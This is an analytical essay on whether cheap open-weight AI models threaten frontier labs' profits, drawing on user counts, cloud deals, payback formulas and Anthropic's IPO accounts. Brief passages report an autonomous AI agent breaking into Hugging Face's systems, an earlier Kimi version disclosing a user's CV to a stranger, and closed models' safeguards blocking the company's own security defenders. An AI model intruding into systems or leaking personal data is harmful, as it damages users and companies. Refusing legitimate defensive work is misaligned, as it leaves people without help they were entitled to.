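Most people will never download a model. They use an app they know or one built into a product they already have, which gives the owners of popular products a large advantage. The numbers below come from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report; Rijo's (2026) *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*; and Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

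| Product | Users | Period counted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than 1.2 billion | Week | December 2026 |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | Month | October 2026 |
| AI Mode in Google Search | More than 1 billion | Month | July 2026 |

Comparing ChatGPT's weekly users with rivals' monthly users understates its lead, because monthly counts include people who open an app only once a month. In early 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had six times as many web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app.

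More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, about 8% of its weekly users. In February, OpenAI reported 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, together between 6% and 7% of its 900 million weekly users. The share of users who pay has therefore risen, although over 90% still pay nothing. A free chatbot built on an open-weight model has little to offer these non-paying users, since they already have a free one, but it could limit what OpenAI charges its paying users.

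Google's Gemini app grew by about 54% in the year to October 2026, despite ChatGPT's head start. ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reported in late September that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up about 50% from 800 million in October 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. People can use both apps, so one company's growth needn't come at the other's expense. But a saved chat history, which Taboga counts among the switching costs, does not seem to keep people from trying a second product.

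Google can also put AI in front of people who never chose an AI app. AI Mode is part of Google Search, and Google earns money from it whether or not anyone subscribes. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that revenue from search and related products rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that searches grew at their fastest rate in five years. Google's chief executive credits the company's investment in AI. If chatbot subscriptions became almost free, Google could still fund Gemini from advertising. OpenAI is only starting to build an advertising business, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to sell ads.

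Companies can buy AI through a cloud provider they already use. An Amazon cloud customer already has a contract, a security review and a way to pay, so it can add Claude without approving a new supplier. This has helped Anthropic reach large customers quickly. But Amazon holds the customer's contract, and it sells its own models and those of other developers in the same catalogue. Microsoft and Google also sell Claude alongside their own products.

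The cloud companies charge for this access. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as a selling cost. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue but receives $80. A cloud company could more easily ask for a larger share if it had good open-weight models to sell instead.

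### Trust, liability and data location

Banks, hospitals, law firms and government agencies often can't use a model, however good it is, without a contract that says where their data will be stored, who can audit the system and who will pay if something goes wrong. Taboga points out that downloaded weights provide none of this. Chinese suppliers face an additional problem, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. Taboga also mentions that in 2026 an earlier version of Kimi disclosed a user's CV to a stranger.

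But the contract doesn't have to come from the company that trained the model. A cloud company can run Kimi K3 in Virginia or Frankfurt and promise that no data will leave the data center. Taboga accepts that an open-weight model can run on trusted local servers without sending prompts to its developer, though customers would still have to check the weights for risks. The cloud company may be less willing to accept liability for a model it did not train. For most other guarantees, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at least as credible as OpenAI or Anthropic, and many customers have trusted them with sensitive data for years.

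Closed models also carry risks. A government order cut off customers' access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026, which could not have happened if they had the model's weights on their own machines. Mowshowitz lists data retention issues with Fable among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

In July, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, and its security team turned to leading American models for help. Thompson quotes a news report that the models' safeguards could not distinguish the defenders from an attacker. The team instead ran Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 logs. Hugging Face now advises others to have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure, partly so that stolen passwords and other evidence stay there. An open-weight model may be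 the safer choice for customers who do this kind of work.

### When someone else owns the advantage

OpenAI has ChatGPT, which a billion people use habitually, and both independent labs have good coding agents. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have a more secure hold on most of the other advantages in Taboga's argument. This matters a great deal to investors because the independent labs could lose their profits even if the AI industry as a whole keeps its own.

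Suppose a software company sells an AI assistant for $30 a month. It pays a frontier lab $12 for the model and spends $8 on everything else, which leaves $10 in profit. Then an open-weight model that costs $3 to run becomes good enough to replace the lab's model. Even if competition forces the software company to lower its price to $25, its profit rises to $14. The lab loses the full $12 in revenue, or $9 if it matches the cheaper model's price. If competition instead pushed the assistant's price below $21, the software company would also be worse off, and its customers would get most of the benefit.

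Microsoft is in roughly this position, even though it has invested in OpenAI. Thompson warns that the labs have to keep building products for end users, which threatens software companies, but says that access to competitive models may help those companies resist.

Google's position is more mixed because cheap models hurt sales of its own, but its cloud business can host anyone's. Xinhua reports that Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.71 billion in the third quarter and that its operating profit tripled to $11.12 billion. Some of that revenue comes from Anthropic. If customers left Claude for an open-weight model on Google's servers, Google would lose some revenue from Anthropic but gain some from hosting the open-weight model.

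Share prices after the release of Kimi K3 partly support this distinction. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which mainly sell models, fell steeply. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have many other businesses, lost only 0.7% and 1.3%, and Xiaomi rose 3.9%. The American evidence hardly supports the distinction, although Taboga thinks it does. Futures tied to Anthropic's shares fell 1.8% and those tied to OpenAI's fell 5.0%, while Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 6.5% and Meta 5.2%. On those numbers, owning a search engine or a social network gave no protection. The futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges with few buyers and sellers, so their prices may be a poor guide to what investors in the labs thought.

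### The open-source software precedent

In the 1990s, companies that sold operating systems and databases faced a similar threat from Linux and other open-source programs, which were free and which anyone could inspect and change. Many established companies expected their profits to vanish. Taboga notes that three decades later free and paid software coexist profitably, and he thinks the same will happen in AI.

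Free programs suited organisations with their own engineers, very large installations or strict security needs. Most other customers kept paying for a working system and somebody to call when it failed. Free web servers also made it cheaper to build websites, which created new demand for paid databases and later for cloud computing. Established companies eventually made money from the free programs too. Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, now sells it on its cloud, and Amazon built a cloud business around open-source databases that it did not own. Red Hat sold support for Linux so successfully that IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019.

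Companies whose products Linux replaced did much less well. Sun Microsystems made servers that ran its own version of Unix, an older operating system. Many of its customers moved to cheaper machines running Linux, and Oracle bought Sun in 2010. An investor who correctly predicted that free software would make the computer industry richer could still have lost most of what they invested in Sun. Taboga acknowledges this kind of loss and warns that labs that depend too heavily on selling access to models could see their margins shrink before they build other businesses.

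In some ways the comparison with Linux makes the labs' position look worse than it is. Copying Linux costs almost nothing, while every answer from an open-weight model uses chips and electricity, so its price can't fall to zero. Volunteers and many companies could keep improving Linux if one sponsor dropped out, but open-weight models depend on a few companies that pay for expensive training, and a model that nobody replaces falls behind within months. Linux also had to become good enough only once, because what people needed from an operating system changed slowly. The labs can stay ahead of free models as long as the labs keep improving their models and customers still care about the difference.

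But a model is much easier to replace than a database. Oracle's customers had stored years of records in its systems and written their own software around them, so leaving could take years even when the alternative was free. The writer who tried Kimi K3 changed models and kept a familiar setup. Oracle could keep collecting fees from existing customers while it built or bought new businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have less time to do the same.

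## What erosion would look like in a lab's accounts

If cheap models are eroding a frontier lab's profits, the damage should appear in its accounts. Customers would pay less for the same work or take some of it elsewhere, and the lab's costs would not fall fast enough to make up for it. But rapid growth can hide a decline, and a few accounting choices can turn a reported profit into a loss.

### What each side predicts

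| Figure | If cheap models are eroding profits | If the lab's advantages hold |
|---|---|---|
| Price per finished task | Falls by more dollars than the cost of serving the task | Falls by no more than the cost of serving the task |
| Serving margin | Falls, even when the lab's chips are busy | Holds steady or rises |
| Revenue per existing customer | Falls, or grows much more slowly than the customer's total AI spending | Keeps pace with the customer's total AI spending |
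| Retention | Customers keep their accounts but move routine work elsewhere | Customers stay and bring new kinds of work |
| Discounts and free credits | Grow, especially when contracts come up for renewal | Shrink, or buy firm commitments in return |
| Development spending needed to hold revenue | Rises faster than revenue | Rises more slowly than revenue |

People quote the serving margin most often, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose a task sells for $1.00 and costs 40 cents to serve. If the price halves and the serving cost falls to 16 cents, the margin rises from 60% to 68%, but profit per task drops from 60 cents to 34. The lab then has to sell 76% more tasks to earn the same profit.

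Counting customers is even less informative, because many use several labs. Telnyx still buys from Anthropic, though most of its agents now run on Chinese models. A better measure is net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers spend this year divided by what they spent last year.

Discounts are ambiguous evidence of erosion. Kahn reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company may have to reduce token prices. Anthropic also offers discounts for multi-year commitments. A lab that fears losing customers would do this, but so would a confident lab with years of chip contracts to cover. It would help to know whether customers who renew get a lower price for the same commitment.

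A lab's accounts don't show the last figure directly, since they report what the lab spends on development, not what it would have to spend just to keep its position. A period of weak releases gives a hint. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to models that people disliked and to a strong rival from OpenAI. If he is right, sales can suffer within months of a lab falling behind.

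### Why fast growth settles so little

Both sides expect revenue to rise while the market is expanding quickly. Two hypothetical labs each had revenue of $10 billion last year and $30 billion this year. At the first, last year's customers now spend $25 billion and new ones spend $5 billion. At the second, last year's customers have cut their spending to $7 billion and new ones spend $23 billion. Net revenue retention is 250% at the first lab and 70% at the second. If retention stays the same and neither lab finds any new customers next year, revenue will rise to $75 billion at the first and fall to $21 billion at the second.

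Outsiders usually see only a lab's total revenue. In Morningstar's interview about Anthropic, PitchBook analyst Rolfes said investors did not know where the company's usage-based revenue came from or whether it would last.

Growth is also a poor guide to profit if the lab is selling too cheaply. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares AI prices with the low prices and free shipping that Amazon used to build its customer base, and predicts that public shareholders will demand wider margins. A company that subsidises its customers is betting that it can charge them more later. Open-weight models make that bet riskier for a lab than it was for Amazon, because they limit how far the lab can raise its prices before customers leave.

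### Amodei's model-by-model argument

Dario Amodei argues that a lab's overall losses can hide a series of profitable models. In August 2025 he gave John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, an example in which each model earns twice its training cost in the year after the lab trains it:

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
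|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

In Amodei's example, the company's losses grow because each model costs ten times as much as the one before. Companies generally record research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so their accounts subtract the cost of the next model from the sales of the current one. Amodei called the example cartoonish. It leaves out the cost of inference, and he declined to say how quickly real models recoup their costs.

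Amodei included inference in a second example, which he gave Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, which leaves $2 billion. While that model is earning money, the lab spends $10 billion training the next one. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. If the next model also cost $1 billion, the company would make $2 billion a year.

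Patel objected that a lab can't treat the next model as optional, because if it stopped training, it would be profitable for about two months and then lose its margin when it no longer had the best model. Amodei replied that he expects spending on each new model to level off rather than stop. He also expects only three or four firms to survive, as in cloud computing, and thinks so few firms would not compete their profits down to zero.

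Levelling off spending helps only if the model still brings in $4 billion. If labs stop increasing their spending because larger models no longer bring much improvement, followers will be able to catch up more easily, and the price of the best model may fall along with its cost. If labs keep improving their models at a constant cost, as Amodei expects, they could keep their lead and their margins. Patel argued that this would require the improvements to continue forever, which Amodei disputed. Amodei accepted that progress might stop after a lab had paid for an expensive model that brought in no extra revenue. He thought the lab would then take a one-time loss and return to its earlier size. If it faced cheap imitators, however, it might not keep even that much business.

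### A test on GPT-5

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, is the strongest published test of this argument. It uses press reports and company statements to estimate whether GPT-5 earned back its development costs. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for single models, so the analysis counts all the company's revenue from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December.

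| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Staff who run the products | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing, without inference | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

Subtracting inference costs from OpenAI's $6 billion in revenue leaves about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. The other running costs use up nearly all of that, and OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of revenue that press reports put at about 20%. Even without those costs, $2 billion is less than half of the $5 billion OpenAI had spent on development in the four months before launch. The margin would have had to be 83% to cover that spending.

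The result depends heavily on the choice of dates. Sevilla and colleagues started counting development costs in April 2025, after OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. Their count therefore leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 built on but includes work that later models could use. They also stopped counting revenue when OpenAI released a successor, although most subscribers presumably stayed. When they extended the test to the first three months of GPT-5.2, gross profit rose to about $4 billion and development costs to more than $7 billion. They thought another three months of sales might be enough to break even.

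Amodei's figures were stylised and described the industry, not Anthropic. Sevilla and colleagues note that Anthropic projected a gross margin of about 40% in December 2025. At that margin, OpenAI would have earned $2.4 billion during GPT-5's four months, which is still too little. The result is good evidence that one important model did not pay for itself quickly. It is weaker evidence about cheap models, because Sevilla and colleagues blame GPT-5's short life on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from another frontier lab.

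### How much a version can earn

A model version's lifetime profit depends on how quickly customers leave it and how quickly the market grows. If both rates stay constant, the value today of everything the version will earn after paying for inference is

**lifetime serving profit = m × R / (d + r − g)**

Here m is the serving margin, R is the version's annual revenue at the start, d is the rate at which its market share decays, g is the rate at which the market grows, and r is the discount rate on later profits. The rates are continuous, so revenue after t years is R × e^((g − d)t). Discounting the profit at each moment and adding it all up gives the formula. It works only if d + r is greater than g. Otherwise the discounted profits never shrink and their sum is infinite, so the assumption of constant rates has broken down.

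Suppose a version has a 50% margin and starting revenue of $10 billion a year, and the discount rate is 0.1. If its share decays at 3.2 a year, the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate from OpenRouter, it loses about 96% of that share in a year.

| Market growth (g) | Size of market after a year | Lifetime serving profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12 times as large | $6.3 billion |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times as large | $2.8 billion |
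| 1.0 | 2.7 times as large | $2.2 billion |
| 0 | Unchanged | $1.5 billion |

OpenRouter grew at a rate of about 2.5, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue grew at only 1.1 and 1.5. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a version's lifetime revenue from the measured decline of the median frontier version, without assuming a constant rate of decline. With the same margin and starting revenue, their figures imply a profit of about $6.0 billion at OpenRouter's growth rate and $2.7 billion at a growth rate of 1.0, so the simple formula is roughly right.

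The decay rate is the weakest number in the example, because large companies probably leave more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. If d were 1.6 instead of 3.2 and the market grew at 1.0, lifetime profit would be $7.1 billion instead of $2.2 billion. If competition cut the price by a fifth and volume didn't change, starting revenue would fall to $8 billion and the margin to 37.5%. At the original decay rate, the version would then earn $1.3 billion over its lifetime, 40% less than without the price cut.

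Zhang and colleagues compared the serving profit from ten closed versions with the estimated cost of each one's final training run. To estimate profit, they allocated each lab's revenue among its versions according to their shares on OpenRouter and assumed a 60% margin. Profit ranged from 0.1 to 28 times the cost of the run, with a median of 2.6. Most of the training costs are low-confidence estimates, but the median fits Amodei's claim if "development" means only the final run.

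It fits much less well if development includes all the spending beyond the final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing in 2025 as on the final runs of the versions they released that year. A version that earned 2.6 times the cost of its final run would cover about a quarter of research spending on that scale, although one very successful version could pay for several failures.

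### What outlasts the version

The rest of the research bill pays for data, training methods, software and base models that the lab can use again after a version becomes obsolete. Zhang and colleagues call this carried-forward capability. Judging by how fast a developer's lead shrinks after a strong release, it loses about 40–50% of its value a year (a continuous rate of 0.5 to 0.7), compared with 96% for a version.

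This helps explain how Anthropic stayed the largest earner on OpenRouter while all its older models faded. It is also the best argument against concluding from the payback formula that training models is a bad business. But the estimate is imprecise. It comes from 47 cases where a release raised a developer's position, and the 90% confidence interval for the main calculation runs from 0.17 to 1.42.

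How a lab divides its spending between the two determines how much of it only replaces what competitors have made obsolete. If spending grows at rate g and the results lose value at rate d, that share settles at

**replacement share = d / (d + g)**

If spending grows at 1.0, the replacement share is 76% for versions and 38% for carried-forward capability that loses value at 0.6. A lab that spends $20 billion on development would need about $15 billion of it just to replace lost value if all the spending goes into versions, or $7.5 billion if it all goes into carried-forward capability.

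No developer discloses the split, and it would be hard to make in practice because the same experiment may both improve the next version and teach researchers something they will use for years. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several splits on reported figures for 2025. This table shows each lab's revenue minus inference costs and the year's loss of value, in billions of dollars, before deducting staff and other costs.

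| Assumption about research computing | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All of it builds versions | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| Half builds versions; the rest loses value at 0.65 a year | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| A tenth builds versions; the rest loses value at 0.65 a year | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| A tenth builds versions; the rest loses value at 0.25 a year | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| All of it loses value at the official US rate for software, 0.40 a year | +0.6 | +0.4 |

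At the measured rates, the results are negative for every split. But the confidence interval for carried-forward capability includes 0.25, and at that value both labs' results are positive. So investors who know a lab's revenue and total development spending still can't tell whether it is building lasting value or spending just to keep its position.

How long a lab keeps selling a model is a poor guide to how long the model stays valuable. Zhang and colleagues found that the median of 141 dated releases from four developers stayed available for 16 months. Developers typically gave final notice of retirement after 11 months, when a version had already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. Spreading a model's cost evenly over 16 months would therefore overstate profit in the earlier months and understate it in the later ones.

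### Accounting choices that change the answer

Labs often announce an annualised run rate instead of revenue. A run rate has no standard definition, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes it as a headline rather than an audited figure. At a fast-growing company, it can be much higher than actual revenue. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in late May 2026, while Kahn gives its actual revenue for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion. An unusually busy month also inflates the run rate, since customers who pay by the token can use less the next month.

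Labs may also book sales through cloud companies differently. A company that controls the service it sells is the principal and books the full price, as Anthropic does, while an agent books only its own share. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a lab's model, the cloud company keeps $20 and inference costs the lab $40. The lab keeps $40 either way, but its margins look different:

| Method | Revenue | Serving margin | Profit after the cloud company's share |
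|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | $100 | 60% | $40, or 40% of revenue |
| Net | $80 | 50% | $40, or 50% of revenue |

Gross booking therefore makes a lab look larger, with a higher serving margin, than a rival that books net. It also means that if more customers start buying through cloud companies, the lab's serving margin stays the same while its profit falls.

Stock-based pay costs shareholders part of their stake in the company, but labs usually leave it out of their adjusted operating margin. Sevilla and colleagues cite $6 billion in stock awards at OpenAI in 2025, nearly half of that year's revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a profit of about $1.8 billion. If that figure leaves out stock-based pay, awards on the scale of OpenAI's, about $1.5 billion a quarter, would use up most of the profit.

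Convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, can distort the final profit or loss even more. When the shares rise in value, so does the company's debt to the noteholders, and the company records a loss even though it pays out no money. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion, but its net loss was $60.4 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors attribute the difference mainly to revaluations of this kind. Mowshowitz explains Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion the same way and notes that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. If cheap models reduced a lab's valuation, the lab would record a gain, because its remaining convertible notes would fall in value.

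A lab can count the cost of serving free users as cost of revenue or as marketing, since a free chatbot also attracts paying customers. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, and nearly as much on inference for free users. Its margin for the year was about 66% counting only paying users' inference, and 33% with free users' inference included. Sevilla and colleagues had to revise their own analysis in March 2026, partly because they had counted free users' inference as marketing. In Zhang and colleagues' estimates for 2025, leaving out free users' inference turns all of OpenAI's negative results positive.

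Labs also have to decide which computing counts as research and which as serving customers. The same chips may train a new model at night and answer requests during the day, and tests on a model already on sale could reasonably count as either. Anthropic recorded $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion for research computing. If it had classified a tenth of the research computing as serving, its recorded serving cost would have been 40% higher.

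## What the labs' accounts show

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, and nearly $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. The cost of serving customers grew much more slowly, so its serving margin rose steeply while capable open-weight models were becoming cheaper and easier to get. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that cheap models had already eroded Anthropic's profits. In the third quarter, however, price cuts began to reduce revenue measurably, and extra computing capacity was expensive. OpenAI has published much less, and its growth may have stopped in the autumn.

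### Anthropic's sales and computing costs

The first detailed accounts of an independent frontier lab came out on 26 October 2026, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added unaudited figures for the third quarter.

Annual revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. The table combines quarterly figures from Parekh, Tully and Sacra. Some computing costs are calculated from their other figures.

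| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.04 billion | About $3.0 billion | $0.67–0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

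Until the end of 2025, Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned from customers. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than twice what it spent on computing, and it reported its first operating profit of the period, $974 million. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term computing capacity, which cost much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges don't involve cash and have nothing to do with competition. Without them, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter.

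Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%. Adjusted profit still rose, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. The preliminary figures that Mowshowitz discussed, $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% margin, were both too low.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, which it attributes to the higher cost of short-term capacity. If it used no short-term capacity in the second quarter, that capacity would have to cost about 50% more than contracted capacity to explain the whole fall. But all its computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and its other capacity cost only $4.9 billion in the third, so it must have used some short-term capacity in the second quarter unless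 its spending on other capacity fell. If it spent about $0.7 billion on short-term capacity that quarter, the extra cost would have to be about 75%. Anthropic says only that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more", so its explanation is plausible but outsiders can't confirm it.

### Why the ratio is not a serving margin

Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that revenue per dollar of computing is a poor measure of how profitable each customer is, because the computing total includes the cost of training new models. Suppose a lab has $100 in revenue and spends $15 on computing to serve customers and $33 on computing for research, for a ratio of 2.08. If it raises research spending to $43, the ratio falls to 1.72, though its customers are exactly as profitable as before. If research spending instead stays at $33 but competition forces the lab to cut prices by 17%,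 with no change in use, the ratio falls by about the same amount and the lab earns less from each customer.

Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which left a serving margin of about 85% of revenue. That cost was 135% higher than a year earlier, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. The serving margin therefore rose from about 12% to about 85% during a year in which open-weight models improved quickly.

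Anthropic's 85% margin is the strongest evidence in any lab's accounts against the claim that cheap models erode the value of frontier labs. Palazzolo interprets it the same way in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The margin is also far above the roughly 60% that Dylan Patel estimated for late 2025.

The 85% depends on how Anthropic divides its computing between customers and research. Kahn's other figure, $9.7 billion for research computing, can't all be computing, because Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure for the half-year was $8.9 billion by Sacra's figures. The $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay. If the whole $2.4 billion serving cost was computing, about $6.5 billion went to research, which is less than three times the serving cost rather than four times.

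Moving a tenth of that $6.5 billion to serving would lower the margin to 81%. Moving half of it would lower the margin to 65%. Even if Anthropic had used every chip to serve customers, the margin would have been 45%. The ratio of revenue to computing is useful for this kind of check, because it sets a rough minimum for the serving margin:

**minimum serving margin = 1 − 1 / (revenue per dollar of computing)**

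The minimum was 52% in the second quarter of 2026 and 42% in the third. Both figures leave out smaller serving costs, such as customer support, and the share of sales that cloud companies keep, which Anthropic records as a selling cost. If cloud companies handled 30% of Anthropic's sales and kept a fifth of that money, they would take another 6% of revenue.

Anthropic's 85% margin gives it a lot of room to cut prices, but also gives competitors a lot of room to undercut it. A margin that high doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are safe from imitation. Parekh expects OpenAI to use the margins in the prospectus to set its own prices.

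### What price cuts cost Anthropic

Anthropic says that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been 3.5% higher, and growth over the quarter would have been 52% instead of 47%. At that pace, prices would fall by about 13% in a year. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter fell by 17% a year, which is fairly close, although the two estimates measure different things.

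The price cuts reduced profit proportionally more than revenue because they didn't lower the cost of serving customers. Adding $600 million back to both would raise the adjusted operating margin from 15% to about 18%, close to the second quarter's 19%. This overstates the damage if the lower prices attracted extra work. Still, price cuts seem to account for most of the fall in margin, although Anthropic's explanation emphasises computing costs.

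Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models don't need to win market share to limit what the labs can charge. The $600 million fits that argument because it reflects lower prices for customers who stayed. But competition from OpenAI would explain the cuts equally well, since OpenAI was offering some of Anthropic's customers large discounts at the time. In either case, the cost so far is small compared with the $5.4 billion rise in quarterly revenue.

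The figure also leaves out customers who switched from Opus to a cheaper Claude model or moved some work to another supplier. Both would reduce Anthropic's revenue without counting as a price cut. At Rippling, which makes HR software, Anthropic's models did 57% of the engineers' coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16%. By October the positions had reversed, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. Parekh adds that OpenAI gave discounts to the coding company Replit, the training company DataCamp and an American bank.

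Anthropic has been stricter about discounts. Parekh reports that, according to managers at three software companies, Anthropic ends the discount on a minimum-spending contract once they reach the contract's limit. They must then negotiate a new agreement or pay more. This could be a sign of confidence, but a lab that has to rent extra capacity at high short-term prices also has little reason to sell extra tokens cheaply. The policy could become harder to maintain once cheaper capacity arrives.

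Customers did commit to more future spending. The contracted revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn rose 28%, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Sales grew faster, however, and the September total equals only about a fifth of a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. So the discounts gave Anthropic some security, but customers can still easily withdraw most of their spending.

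### Old customers and large customers

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year before. If both figures compare the same periods, existing customers provided nearly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue. Revenue from these customers grew rapidly over the year to September, whereas the erosion argument implies that it should fall or grow slowly.

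But a year-over-year measure is slow to show a change. A customer that spent $1 million a quarter in 2025, $12 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $9 million in the third would still count as 900%, even though its spending had just fallen by 25%.

More recent figures on spending by the largest customers are less reassuring. Sacra reports that the top five provided about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, so they must have provided about 29% in the first half. If their share was the same in the first and second quarters, these five spent only about 6% more in the third quarter than in the second, while all other customers spent over 60% more.

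This estimate is rough because the published percentages are rounded and the top five companies may have changed over the period, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. Companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter can most easily negotiate discounts, build routers or train their own models, as Cursor did. If cheap models were starting to take business from Anthropic, the first signs would probably appear among its largest customers. A less worrying explanation is that these customers adopted Claude early and had less room to grow.

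Smaller customers more than made up for it. By September more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Those who spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement would reduce its sales regardless of model prices.

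### How far Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Some slowdown in percentage growth was inevitable at this size, but the dollar increase also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

Mowshowitz lists several causes. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, some customers objected to how Anthropic retained data from Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Some also claim that customers use less AI in the summer. Astra can explain only a little of the quarter, since OpenAI released it in September. Mowshowitz doesn't list cheap open-weight models, although Kimi K3 came out in July and open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose from under 4% in June to 14% in August.

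He expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but the run rate gives this only limited support. It was $47 billion in late May, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported in August that it had passed $65 billion. Sacra dates the $65 billion to July and estimates $80 billion for the end of October. By these figures, the run rate rose by $18 billion in about two months and then by $15 billion in about three. If it stayed at $80 billion for the whole fourth quarter, Anthropic would take in $20 billion, 18% more than in the third. To match the third quarter's growth of 47%, it would need nearly $25 billion.

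Development spending is the strongest evidence for the erosion argument. Computing expense rose by 78% in the third quarter while revenue rose by 47%. Anthropic's accounts would show this pattern if it had to train more just to keep its customers, but also if it had expanded research because it expected a good return, or had paid too much for short-term capacity. One quarter of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

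### A paper loss and real cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, more than three times its revenue. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments account for $94.3 billion of it. A related adjustment to agreements to buy such notes added another $8.8 billion in the first half. In that half, the two items together exceeded the net loss of $80.7 billion, so other income, presumably interest, more than covered the operating loss of $0.7 billion. Parekh gives a loss of $7.7 billion for 2025.

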